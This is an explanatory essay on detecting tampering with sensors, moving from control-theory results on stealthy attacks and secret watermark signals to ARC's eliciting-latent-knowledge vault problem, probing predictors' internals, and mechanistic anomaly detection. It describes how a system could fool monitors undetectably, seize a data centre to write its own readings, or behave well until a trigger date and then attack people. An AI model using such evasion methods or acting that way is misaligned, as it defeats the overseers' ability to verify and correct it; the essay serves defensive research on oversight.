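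In a covert attack, the attacker changes the plant and subtracts the effect of that change from the sensor readings. *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) classes covert attacks as perfectly undetectable, and notes that they require both access to the system and knowledge of it. It proposes a changing code as a defence, which makes sense if the attacker's knowledge is easier to take away than their access. Pasqualetti and colleagues simulated a similar attack on a water network, in which water disappears from a reservoir while the readings from all seven pressure sensors look normal. If the network had also had a flow meter in the right place, the attacker would have had to corrupt that too.

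### How much damage noise can hide

Noise in real plants makes false sensor signals easier to hide. Pasqualetti and colleagues note that an attack that is undetectable in a noise-free plant remains undetectable when noise is added. Noise can also hide attacks that would be detectable without it, because a small false signal can pass for noise.

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, measured how much an attacker can gain from perfect tampering, which they call a strictly stealthy attack.

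For imperfect attacks, the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much the attack changes the distribution of records. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between a record's probabilities with and without the attack. It is 0 when the two distributions are equal, and it adds up over time. An attack is ε-stealthy if, for any detector that keeps its miss rate below a fixed level, the false-alarm rate cannot shrink faster than about e^(−ε*k*) as the number of readings *k* grows. With ε = 0.01, a detector needs roughly 460 readings to bring false alarms down to 1 per cent, and with ε = 0.0001 it needs about 46,000.

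Bai and colleagues then bound the damage. They measure it as the controller's squared error about the quantities that the sensors measure, in units of the normal variance of the gap between forecast and reading. For a plant with one sensor, the attack adds at most *D* to this error, where

*D* − ln(1 + *D*) = 2ε.

This gives *D* ≈ 0.21 at ε = 0.01 and *D* ≈ 0.02 at ε = 0.0001. For small ε, making an attack a hundred times harder to detect reduces the damage only about tenfold. In a large class of plants, an attacker can reach the bound.

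At ε = 0 the bound is 0, so a strictly stealthy attacker does no damage. This result doesn't cover the vault, because the model assumes that the attacker changes only the commands sent to the plant and does not tamper with the sensors, and that the plant has no zero dynamics. The thief who siphons the tank also rewrites the meter, and so can steal the water with perfect stealth. The damage measure also counts only quantities that the sensors measure, so it might not register the diamond being swapped for a good replica.

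Marelli, Sui and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Approach to Detection of Attacks for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, extended the theory to nonlinear plants that change over time, with attackers who replace the sensor readings. A detector there sees only one history of the plant, so they asked whether an attack changes the long-run statistics. If it does, confidence in detecting it approaches certainty as readings accumulate. An attack that ends leaves no such change, which again favours a thief who needs to act only once. A detector with a limited time window can still catch a short attack, but with less confidence.

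Recent work distinguishes attacks that beat every detector from those that beat only the detector in use. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) splits a false signal into a part that never affects the alarm's misfit and a part that does but may stay below the threshold. Better tuning helps only with the second part, and some signals stay below the threshold however the detector is tuned. But *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) stresses that an attack hidden from one common type of detector may be visible to another. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) uses likelihoods rather than one particular alarm to work out the trade-off between damage and stealth in continuous-time plants. A plant operator told that an attack is "stealthy" needs to know whether it evades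 every detector or only the one in use.

### Secret test signals

A genuine recording replayed once, like the thief's tape in the vault, gets past every detector that looks only at observations. An overseer can still catch the replay by adding a small, secret random signal to the controls and checking that the readings respond to it. Engineers call this dynamic watermarking.

Take a plant with one quantity *x* that follows

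*x*ₜ₊₁ = *a* *x*ₜ + *b*(*u*ₜ + *s*ₜ) + *w*ₜ,

where *u* is the normal command, *s* the secret signal and *w* random disturbance. The overseer knows *a*, *b*, *u* and *s*, and can subtract their effects from each new reading. If the sensor is honest, only *w*ₜ is left over, and it has no correlation with *s*ₜ. If the readings come from an old recording, they contain the echo of an old secret signal. Subtracting the current one then leaves −*b* *s*ₜ in the remainder, which does correlate with *s*ₜ. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) explains replay detection this way, and points out the cost: a stronger signal is easier to check but makes the plant harder to control.

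Suppose *b* = 1, the disturbance has a standard deviation of 1 and the secret signal has a standard deviation of 0.3. The signal raises the plant's variance by 9 per cent. The correlation is 0 for an untampered sensor, and about −0.28 for a replay if the controller reacts to the old readings as it did the first time. Over 100 readings, this difference gives an AUROC of about 0.98. A detector with the same readings but without the secret signal would have an AUROC of 0.5.

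The detector reads both the secret signal and the observation, so the faker would have to match their joint distribution, which is impossible without knowing the secret.

Recent papers extend the method beyond simple linear plants. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) applies it to cars seen by a camera. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) shows how to choose a test signal for nonlinear plants, weighing detection against lost performance, without redesigning the controller. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) is closest to the vault. Its controller is a neural network that works from camera images. Nobody has a neat equation for these images, so a learned model predicts how the scene should respond to each control input, and the detector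 checks the images for the secret signal's effect.

However, Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that in linear plants, secret signals make no difference to whether undetectable attacks exist. The plant's responses to the attack and to the test signal add up, so a faker who alters live readings, rather than replacing them, leaves the response to the test signal intact. The faker who adds 4, 2 and 1 to the tank's meter would still pass if the overseer secretly twitched the valve. Replay is a common and easy way to fake readings, but it is not the hardest to detect.

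An overseer could dim the vault's lights in a secret pattern. Old footage played on a screen would lack the pattern, but software that adds a diamond to the live picture could preserve it. The pattern must also stay secret from the system that runs the vault, which is hard if that system operates the lights.

### More sensors, and harder ones

The results for physical plants are a fairly good argument for responding to tampering by building better sensors. Adding a fourth meter that reads *x*₁ − *x*₂ to the earlier example forces a faker to change at least three readings instead of two. A few well-chosen protected sensors can do more than many unprotected ones, and one protected sensor may be enough if the overseer understands the plant.

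ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives reasons to doubt that AI systems could tamper with sensors without leaving a trace, just as it is hard to imagine a human rebellion today that left none. Developers could deploy many redundant sensors and hire people to try to fool them. AI systems could help design the sensors and find their weaknesses. The overseer only needs a way to judge whether a given record of actions and observations *might* involve tampering, not an instrument that detects every instance, and can reject anything odd. Many frightening plans also involve building an outside agent to do the tampering, and close supervision might catch that step.

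ARC has two reasons for not relying on this. First, a predictor might learn to count whatever ends up in a dataset in some data centre as a sensor reading. A system that took over the data centre could then write any readings it liked, however good the cameras were, just as if the faker in the three-meter example controlled all three meters. Second, the defenders would be safe only while they kept their physical advantage, and one mistaken assumption or outside shock could end it. This extends the vault report's worry about guarding the diamond against its own guard. ARC also warns that repeatedly patching the measurements could produce systems that work well for a long time and then fail suddenly and catastrophically.

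The first of these objections seems stronger to me than it would for a power grid, and the control theory helps explain why.

A grid engineer can write down the matrix *H* and check whether the protected readings determine every unknown that matters. Nobody has such a matrix for a building full of locks, people and software, let alone for the wider world, so nobody can check whether hardened cameras leave a gap. The cameras may record the same images whether or not the diamond is genuine.

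ARC also considers the more modest aim of making sensors so hard to fool that no plan would do it by accident. Tampering would then require a planner that in some sense tries to tamper, and an overseer could look for ways to distinguish this from trying to do the task. ARC expects it to be difficult both to build such sensors and to make this distinction, which depends on evidence from inside the AI system rather than from the sensors.

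## What a predictor's internals can add, and when

Evidence from inside an AI system is also limited by the system's input. A predictor computes its internal activations from earlier footage and an action sequence by fixed arithmetic, so the same input always produces the same activations. A probe computes a score from those activations, so it is in effect a rule applied to the input. Anyone with the input, a copy of the network and enough time could compute the same score.

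Information theory expresses this limit as the data-processing inequality. Let *T* be whether tampering takes place, *X* the predictor's input and *g*(*X*) the activations. The mutual information *I*(*T*; *X*) is the average number of bits by which knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *T*. Then

*I*(*T*; *g*(*X*)) ≤ *I*(*T*; *X*).

This holds because a function gives each input exactly one value, though different inputs may share a value. Suppose the vault has four equally likely action sequences, and two of them tamper with the camera. Anyone who knows the sequence knows whether tampering takes place, so the sequence carries one bit about tampering. If a layer of the network has the same activations for one guarding sequence and one tampering sequence, its activations reveal whether tampering takes place only half the time, so the layer carries half a bit. No layer can carry more than the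 one bit in the sequence. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001) proves the corresponding result for forecasting, that no summary of the past predicts the future better than the whole past does.

A predictor's internals can't help if its input is the same whether or not tampering occurs. If a thief loops the camera and neither the earlier footage nor the vault's commands show any sign of it, every probe has an AUROC of 0.5. The same is true of a probe on a model that receives only the recorded footage, such as a large model acting as judge, because that probe is an observation-only detector. The vault's predictor is more promising because it also receives the action sequence.

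### Making a difference usable

Mutual information describes what an ideal observer could conclude if they knew exactly how every sequence of commands turns out. Real overseers and simple classifiers can conclude far less, and the predictor may already have done computations that they can't do.

For example, suppose two switches control the screen, and it comes down when exactly one of them is on. The switch positions completely determine whether there is tampering. But if all four settings are equally common, a linear probe on the raw positions, which computes a weighted sum of them, has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever weights it uses. If one unit in the predictor computes "exactly one switch is on", a linear probe on that unit has an AUROC of 1. The unit adds no information to the switch positions, but it does a calculation that the linear probe can't.

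Processing data by a fixed rule cannot add information in the standard sense, yet AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength from little more than the rules of the game. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) resolves this general puzzle by measuring information relative to an observer with limited computing power. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell, but a limited one does better to learn the recurring objects that move across the grid.

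They call the structure that such an observer can extract from data *epiplexity*, and they warn that a lot of it does not guarantee help with any particular task. A predictor could learn a lot about the vault but nothing that helps detect tampering. It could also encode the relevant difference in a form that nobody can feasibly extract.

The predictor has one large advantage over a tampering classifier trained from scratch on commands. It learns how commands affect the room from ordinary footage, which is plentiful and needs no labels. The classifier would have to learn the same physics from the few cases that people can label.

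### Why unfamiliar plans make a poor alarm

A simpler detector that flags any action sequence unlike the trusted set would catch tampering, but it would also flag most capable plans. With ten possible commands at each of 1,000 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences, and a trusted set of a million covers practically none of them.

The test therefore needs a measure of similarity, but similar commands can have very different effects. A harmless plan that locks the usual doors in a new order might differ from every trusted plan in 400 commands, while changing one command in a trusted plan could make the camera replay old footage. A test that counts changed commands would rank the harmless plan as far more suspicious than the one that tampers with the camera.

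If 10 out of 1,000 unfamiliar plans tamper, flagging all 1,000 doesn't help the overseer find those 10. Rejecting all 1,000 would prevent the tampering, but it would leave the owner with plans much like those people already understand, which are not good enough to stop a skilled thief.

The Alignment Research Center distinguishes unusual inputs from inputs that the model processes in an unusual way. A plan can be strange without causing unusual processing, and vice versa. The center later started from this distinction when it proposed comparing the reasons behind forecasts. A probe instead tries to read a fact about the vault directly, which can work only if the predictor computes that fact.

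### Does an accurate forecast require knowing about the tampering?

Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor must take tampering into account to forecast what the camera shows once it stops showing what is really in the room. Suppose a thief takes the diamond from behind a screen that shows the camera a picture of it. A predictor that tracks the thief but misses the screen will forecast an empty pedestal, although the footage will still show a diamond.

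One way to make the argument precise is to assume that the predictor is a Bayes net, a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Some variables might be as broad as "is the diamond in the room?" and others as narrow as the voltage on a wire. The predictor takes the earlier footage and the action sequence as given, computes the joint probabilities of everything else, and uses them to predict the later footage. If it forecasts a diamond because someone will tamper with the camera, the tampering must appear somewhere in those joint probabilities.

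Christiano and colleagues accept that a trained network will be messier than a Bayes net, with rough heuristics, correlations and different methods for different situations. They still expect its methods to include something like inference in a Bayes net. They also use the Bayes net to look for cases in which a training method fails, and for that purpose a network that works this way only has to be possible. But a probe works only if the actual network represents the tampering.

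The argument also assumes that the predictor represents the theft. A predictor that represents neither the theft nor the screen will also forecast footage of a diamond, because its two errors cancel out. Accurate forecasts of good-looking footage are therefore weak evidence that the predictor represents what happened in the room.

Training does not necessarily correct this. A common training loss is the average of

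−log *p*(after | before, action),

which penalises the predictor for giving low probability to the footage that the camera actually records. The loss depends on the network's internals only through its forecasts. If guarding the diamond and tampering with the camera lead to the same distribution of later footage, the predictor can treat the two plans alike without any increase in loss.

### Two networks with the same forecasts

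A toy vault illustrates this gap. It has eight possible action sequences, and the predictor only has to forecast whether the diamond will be visible.

Network A has two units, "guarded" and "looped camera", and forecasts a visible diamond if either is on. Network B has one unit, "diamond visible", and its weights connect every good-looking sequence directly to that unit.

| Sequences | What happens | A: guarded | A: looped camera | B: diamond visible | Forecast of both |
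|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | The vault guards the diamond | 1 | 0 | 1 | Visible |
| 5 and 6 | A thief takes it while the camera replays old footage | 0 | 1 | 1 | Visible |
| 7 and 8 | A thief takes it in plain view | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not visible |

Among the six good-looking sequences, a probe on network A's "looped camera" unit ranks both tampered ones above all four honest ones, so its AUROC is 1. Network B's unit has the same value for all six, so any probe on it gives them all the same score and has an AUROC of 0.5. More training won't help, because both networks are always right and already have zero loss.

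B is unrealistic mainly because it is a lookup table. No table can hold 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences, so a predictor that is accurate on new plans must compute how commands affect the footage. One part of that computation may track how commands affect the doors, and another how they affect the camera. The network's middle layers could then distinguish these two routes even if later layers merge both into "diamond visible". But a network trained mostly on uneventful nights might learn only that the diamond is visible unless certain commands are missing, without tracking either route.

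### What a predictor can forget

Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, describes which differences a predictor has to keep. *What Is a Macrostate?* lists Crutchfield and Young (1989) among its originators. Its central concept is the *causal state*. Two pasts belong to the same causal state exactly when

P(future | first past) = P(future | second past) for every possible future.

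For example, a process might produce 0s and 1s but never two 0s in a row. After a 1, both symbols are equally likely, and after a 0 the next symbol is always 1. This process has only two causal states, one for pasts that end in 0 and one for pasts that end in 1. A predictor that stores only the last symbol predicts as well as one that stores the whole sequence.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states always predict as well as complete histories, because these states keep "every difference (about the past) that makes a difference (to the future)". Of all sets of states that predict this well, causal states also need the least memory, measured by the entropy of the states. Suppose the camera is looped on 10 per cent of nights and the future footage has the same distribution either way. Remembering whether a night was looped then takes about 0.47 bits and improves no forecast, so a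 minimal predictor merges looped and ordinary nights, as Network B does.

A trained network need not be minimal. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* notes that many sets of states generally predict equally well. Each must divide the pasts at least as finely as the causal states do because, as *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* explains, a state that mixed parts of two causal states would leave more uncertainty about the future. The division can also be finer, as it is in Network A. A large network has room for distinctions it doesn't need, so the theory leaves open whether a probe would find this one.

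The vault's predictor also takes actions as input. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) extends causal states to this case. Two histories are equivalent only if they lead to the same distribution of outputs for every possible sequence of later inputs. If the vault could restart the camera tomorrow and a restart would end the loop, a looped night and a guarded night would belong to different causal states, even if tonight's footage were the same. In the simple version of the vault, which acts once and then observes, no later command can expose the loop.

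### Belief states in trained transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether real networks keep the distinctions that the theory requires. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The transformers received only the symbols and learned to predict the next one.

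An ideal predictor would maintain a belief state, a list η of the probabilities of each hidden state given the symbols so far. After seeing symbol *x* it would update the list to

η′ = η*T*ₓ / sum(η*T*ₓ),

where the matrix *T*ₓ holds the probabilities of emitting *x* while moving from one hidden state to another. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In one process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final layer to the three probabilities, and the map's outputs reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input and fitted the map again, its outputs collapsed to a point, so having 64 numbers to work with does not by itself explain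 the fit.

Another process is closer to the problem of tampering. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that indicates whether the first two differ, and then starts again. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, so remembering the first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. The process has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same forecast for the next symbol.

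The transformer kept them apart. Distances between its internal representations closely followed distances between the belief states (*R*² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and followed distances between next-symbol forecasts much less closely (*R*² of 0.31). Shai and colleagues explain that a difference with no effect on the next symbol may affect a later one, and a predictor that had discarded it would then do worse. The belief states could be recovered from all the layers together, but not from any single layer, including the last. A developer who probes only the last layer could therefore wrongly conclude that a predictor does not represent tampering.

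When tampering eventually affects what a predictor has to forecast, these results support the argument that the predictor must encode information about the tampering. They give that argument much less support when the tampering never does. Many hidden Markov models can generate the same data, and Shai and colleagues expect transformers to track the states of a minimal one, which has no separate states for two routes with identical futures.

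They also cite a transformer for the three-bit process whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It predicts perfectly but doesn't represent the belief states linearly, so a linear probe would miss them. This is a real counterpart to the two toy networks, but, encouragingly, ordinary training found the solution that a linear probe can read.

Shai and colleagues studied processes with only three to five hidden states, and they did not test whether the transformer uses its belief states. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two simulated agents that each respond to the other's output. Linear probes recovered the belief state for each agent with an *R*² of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the transformer's belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence. This moved the forecast about 98 per cent of the way to the one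 that the new belief implies. The method did not work for every process they tried.

Separate beliefs also need fewer dimensions. If each agent has three hidden states and they exchange three symbols, a joint representation can need 26 dimensions, while separate ones need at most 10. This difference could favour a network that represents a thief and a vault separately, which would make probing easier. However, Ehrlich and colleagues found that a coarser record of the agents' behaviour can destroy this separation, and a camera's record of a room is very coarse.

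Several papers extend the original experiment. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) turns the three-state test into a scaling study. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) studies data with several separate hidden parts, and *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for belief states using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) moves from small purpose-built transformers to large language models, which infer the process from the sequence in their context. Together, these papers make it less likely that belief states are peculiar to tiny networks. However, the hidden processes they study affect later symbols, so they provide little evidence about a fake that never affects the predictor's targets.

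### When the distinction lowers the loss

To predict footage accurately, a predictor may need to distinguish tampering from guarding even when the fake is perfect. A perfect fake matches honest footage that looks good, but the tampering plan may produce such footage more or less often than guarding does. In the earlier example, the probability of good-looking footage was 0.99 with the screen and 0.90 with the locks, so a predictor that treats the two plans as the same cannot give the right probability for both.

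A predictor can also sometimes forecast a fake that the overseer cannot distinguish from honest footage. Suppose every plan's commands encode a fresh video drawn from the same distribution as honest footage, and a tampering plan feeds that video to the camera's output. The overseer cannot decode the commands, and the footage it sees has the right distribution. The predictor can forecast the footage frame by frame, but only if it infers that the camera's output will come from the commands.

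A predictor can gain at most the mutual information between the tampering and the later footage, given everything else in its input, by telling tampering from guarding. The table shows this gain for a vault with one way to guard and one way to tamper.

| How the tampering differs from guarding | Gain if half of nights involve tampering | Gain if 1 in 1,000 do |
|---|---|---|
| No difference in the footage | 0 | 0 |
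| Footage looks good with probability 0.99 instead of 0.90 | 0.03 bits per night | 0.0001 bits per night |
| Footage comes from a video in the commands | 1 bit per night | 0.01 bits per night |

Even in the last row, the gain cannot exceed the initial uncertainty about tampering, because a predictor that hedges between the two possibilities can infer from the first few frames which one is true. When tampering is rare, the gain is tiny, and a network might learn thousands of more useful things first. If the training data contains no tampering, the gain is zero, and any distinction the predictor makes between tampering and its absence comes from how it generalises.

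Developers can increase the gain by giving the predictor more to predict. The Alignment Research Center suggests an experiment on a 100-by-100 Game of Life grid with two sensors, each of which reports whether a single cell is alive. In the training data, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single "glider", a small pattern that moves diagonally, has travelled from one to the other. Two separate gliders could produce the same readings. The Center thinks that a model would probably have to predict something extra, such as the whole grid, to learn how the grid behaves. People don't need to be able to interpret these extra targets. If they could, an overseer could judge the targets along with the sensors.

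Later consequences have a similar effect. If training episodes continue until someone opens the vault the next morning, a predictor that has lost track of the diamond will sometimes be wrong about what that person finds. This helps only if the tampering doesn't also fake the morning's record. Like the first random bit in the three-bit process, the diamond's absence then affects a later forecast but not the next one.

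A developer can check for this without inspecting the network's internals. The developer takes a plan that hides the theft behind a screen and changes it so that the screen falls at midnight. If the forecast correctly switches to an empty pedestal at midnight, the predictor has kept track of the missing diamond. The developer has to understand the plan well enough to change it, so the check is easiest for simple kinds of tampering.

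### Reading out the answer

Suppose the predictor does represent the tampering. To find out what it represents, Christiano and colleagues consider training a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply training answers only for cases they understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could fit those answers equally well.

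A *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after watching the predicted footage. People judge the training cases correctly, so both reporters give the same answers on them and have the same loss. Their answers differ when the footage would fool a person.

The human simulator has access to every activation, but it uses them only to recover what a person would see. Christiano and colleagues also give it the earlier footage and the action sequence, as a human judge would have, so its AUROC can exceed 0.5 when people can spot signs of tampering in those. If people can't interpret the action sequence, its answer depends on the footage alone. That makes it an observation-only detector, and perfect tampering reduces its AUROC to 0.5.

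This ambiguity arises easily in Network A. Suppose the trusted set contains sequences 1 to 4, labelled "safe", and sequences 7 and 8, labelled "stolen". A probe that reads the "guarded" unit fits these labels perfectly, and so does one that reads the forecast "diamond visible". When the camera is looped, the first probe correctly outputs "stolen", while the second outputs "safe". If a linear probe can read both values and training favours small weights, it gives each a weight of one half. Guarded sequences then score 1, looped ones 0.5 and openly stolen ones 0. This probe still ranks every looped sequence below every guarded one, but the trusted set doesn't determine where to put the threshold.

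More powerful reporters can simulate human judgement in full, and training may favour this. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator copies their mistakes and so has a lower loss than the direct translator. The human simulator may also be simpler. Christiano and colleagues imagine a Game of Life world in which the predictor tracks individual cells, while people see only the number of live cells in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000 and think in terms of objects. A direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its description grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The rules people use to reason about objects grow more slowly, so the human simulator is simpler for large enough objects.

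This worst-case argument may not apply to systems that people can build today. For its own toy problems, including the one with two gliders, the Alignment Research Center sees very little reason to expect the human simulator to be easier to learn. It expects simply training a classifier to tell the cases apart to work.

Better labels help up to a point. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label what really happened. A reporter that gave the answers an ordinary viewer would give would get some of these cases wrong. But a reporter that made the best possible use of human concepts could get them all right and still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands.

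The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to favour reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. But a reporter could use the activations as a random seed to choose among the situations a viewer would consider possible. Its answers would then vary more without being more accurate. If the seed is statistically independent of the tampering, the proof for observation-only detectors still applies.

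Another proposal is that training could penalise abrupt changes in answers between situations with similar activations. Consider a series of thefts in which the screen goes up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it is too fast for the camera to catch. A direct translator gives nearly the same answer for the last two attempts, since almost the same thing happens in the room, while a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". However, similar activations need not mean similar situations. If the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, adding "not" reverses the meaning but changes the activations very little.

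The human simulator needs the predicted footage, whereas the direct translator needs intermediate results from which the predictor computes it. Several entrants proposed restricting which activations the reporter could use, or how many. The Center's counterexample is a predictor in which working out what a person will believe takes fewer activations than working out what is true. Within a year of publishing the vault report, the Center had shifted almost entirely to comparing the reasons behind forecasts.

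## Checking whether a prediction was reached for the normal reason

A probe tries to read from the predictor's activations whether the diamond is safe. Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022), which describes joint work with Mark Xu, proposes a check that doesn't need this readout. The overseer first finds an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond on the trusted set, where nobody tampers. When the predictor makes the same forecast for a new plan, the overseer tests whether that explanation still applies. If it doesn't, the overseer can reject the plan without knowing what is wrong with it.

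The prediction that the diamond will look safe needs an explanation because it is so specific. It covers millions of pixels, and the predicted images agree across camera angles and barely change from one frame to the next. A mechanistic explanation has to show how the predictor's weights, run on its inputs, lead to this pattern. Christiano therefore sets aside the answer that developers trained the predictor to match reality, because training affects a prediction only through the weights.

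Different predictors need different explanations. A simple predictor might keep a list of objects and predict that each one persists until something removes it. A predictor that simulates physics would represent the diamond only as a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light. Christiano hopes for a heuristic argument that diamonds tend to stay put, since nobody expects to prove this from the simulator's weights. A heuristic argument reaches an estimate from default assumptions and revises it when someone points out a reason to.

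Suppose the explanation for the steady picture in the physics simulator is that light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that stays the same between frames. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the footage doesn't change but the arrangement of atoms does, so the explanation fails. The picture is steady only because the robber noted how the diamond looked and built something that reflects light the same way. If the robber instead makes the camera loop old footage, the explanation fails at a different step, because the camera no longer records light from the pedestal.

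Even a replica that is correct down to the position of each atom would fail the test. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because the forces between them resist small disturbances. Here the robber caused an enormous disturbance that removed all of them, and engineered it to leave an identical arrangement behind. Christiano suggests that an action can plausibly be defined as not stealing the diamond if it keeps the diamond on camera for the normal reason. This definition distinguishes the replica from the original even though no later examination of the object could.

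The proof about observation-only detectors doesn't rule out this check, because the check traces the predictor's computation on the action sequence. Like a probe, it fails if the predictor's input is the same with and without tampering.

### Unusual routes and unusual inputs

Let *f*(*x*) measure how safe the diamond looks in the forecast for plan *x*, and let E[*f*] be its average over the trusted set. For a new plan *x*\*, the proposal asks how much of the difference

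*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

comes from the reasons that make *f* vary on the trusted set, and how much comes from new ones.

Ordinary anomaly detection instead looks for unusual measurements. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Xu described a factory that rejects widgets whose measurements fall several standard deviations from the average. This works as long as bad widgets have odd measurements. Applied to plans, it would also flag real positives that merely differ from the trusted set, and Roger and colleagues want a tampering detector to pass those.

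A model can process an unusual input in its usual way. For example, a model that has learned to add may use the same method on numbers larger than any it saw in training, and Xu would not want an alarm in that case.

A model can also reach its output in an unusual way on an ordinary input. The Alignment Research Center suggests a toy problem in which a model turns a string of 10,000 bits into a picture of lines and shapes, and a second network detects squares near the centre. The detector usually fires because the bits specify a square there, but occasionally it fires because four separate lines happen to form one. The picture contains a square in both cases, and the string may look ordinary even when the square is a coincidence.

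Filan asked about an AI system that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50 and attacks people from then on. He wasn't sure that the attack would count as an anomaly, because the system follows the same plan throughout. Xu replied by supposing that developers train it only up to day 40. Any full explanation of its good behaviour then has to include the step "the date check comes out true". On day 50 this step is false, which is grounds for an alarm even if nobody can tell what the system will do next. But Xu also pointed out that the same test would flag a harmless system in 2024 if every date in its training data fell before 2023.

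### An attribution rule, with numbers

A trained predictor may have a thousand separate heuristics that lead it to forecast a steady picture. Tampering can be one of the reasons for the forecast even if the trusted set contains no tampering, because the predictor may still assign it some probability. The overseer can't tell the good reasons from the bad ones, but if people prepared the trusted set carefully, they may be confident that the bad ones together account for at most a small share ε of the safe-looking forecasts.

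In the simplest version of Christiano's rule, there are *N* reasons that never operate together, and reason *k* produces a safe-looking forecast with probability *p*ₖ. A set *S* of reasons is "plausibly good" if

Σ *p*ₖ (over the reasons in *S*) ≥ (1 − ε)(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ),

where the right-hand sum runs over all *N* reasons. For a new plan, the rule takes whichever plausibly good set explains the least of the forecast. If that set fails to explain it, the rule assumes the worst and flags the plan.

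Suppose the diamond can look safe for three reasons: nobody tries to steal it (probability 0.90), the vault stops a theft (0.0999), or someone tampers with the sensors (0.0001). With ε = 0.001, a plausibly good set must cover at least 99.9 per cent of cases. In a quiet neighbourhood, the probabilities might instead be 0.9994, 0.0005 and 0.0001.

| Reasons in the set | Share with many thefts | Plausibly good? | Share with few thefts | Plausibly good? |
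|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0.9000 | No | 0.9994 | Yes |
| No theft, theft stopped | 0.9999 | Yes | 0.9999 | Yes |
| No theft, tampering | 0.9001 | No | 0.9995 | Yes |
| Theft stopped, tampering | 0.1000 | No | 0.0006 | No |
| All three | 1.0000 | Yes | 1.0000 | Yes |

When there are many thefts, every plausibly good set includes "theft stopped", so a plan that stops a thief passes. One of these sets leaves out tampering, so the rule flags a plan that loops the camera. When there are few thefts, "no theft" is a plausibly good set by itself. That set doesn't explain a stopped theft or a looped camera, so the rule flags both.

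A plausibly good set can leave out a reason exactly when that reason's share is ε or less, so this version of the rule only flags rare reasons. It separates tampering from good behaviour only if ε is at least the total share of tampering and less than the share of the rarest good reason. In the quiet neighbourhood, ε = 0.0002 would work, but no value would work if the trusted set contained no thefts.

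A good reason can also be rare because it is one of very many. Christiano imagines a billion equally important kinds of object permanence, with ε set to one in a billion. The rule can then leave out any one of them, so it flags every forecast that depends on a single kind. He considers these false alarms mild and manageable. Developers could lower ε, or ask the planner for a distribution of plans whose reasons occur about as often as they normally do. Any plausibly good set of reasons would then explain nearly all of the forecasts for a batch of plans taken together.

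The rule also depends on what counts as a set of reasons. Christiano wants the choice to resemble picking terms from a sum, as in the table, rather than training a classifier that can sort individual cases arbitrarily. If "every night except tonight" counted as a set of reasons, it would cover almost the whole trusted set but explain nothing about tonight, so the rule would flag every night.

### When good behaviour looks as suspect as tampering

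The main objection to the proposal is that it can raise false alarms, as in the quiet neighbourhood. People want an AI system to guard the vault because it may find defences that they wouldn't think of, and a new defence is an unusual reason for the diamond to look safe. Christiano acknowledges that the check may work "too well" and flag creative solutions just as it flags tampering. Xu gave Filan the example of a meteor heading for Earth. An AI system would be doing something unprecedented whether it deflected the meteor in some strange new way or used the distraction to start a rebellion.

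David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, pressed this objection in a 2025 series of posts, presented on ARC's own site, about obstacles to ARC's plans. In one example, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond, and the vault's AI system builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so the diamond drops back into place. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would include this battle in "the usual reason" and exclude a looped camera. He expects false alarms whenever a robber brings a somewhat different drill, while some of his former colleagues expect them only in more outlandish cases. He notes that the disagreement is hard to settle without an algorithm to test.

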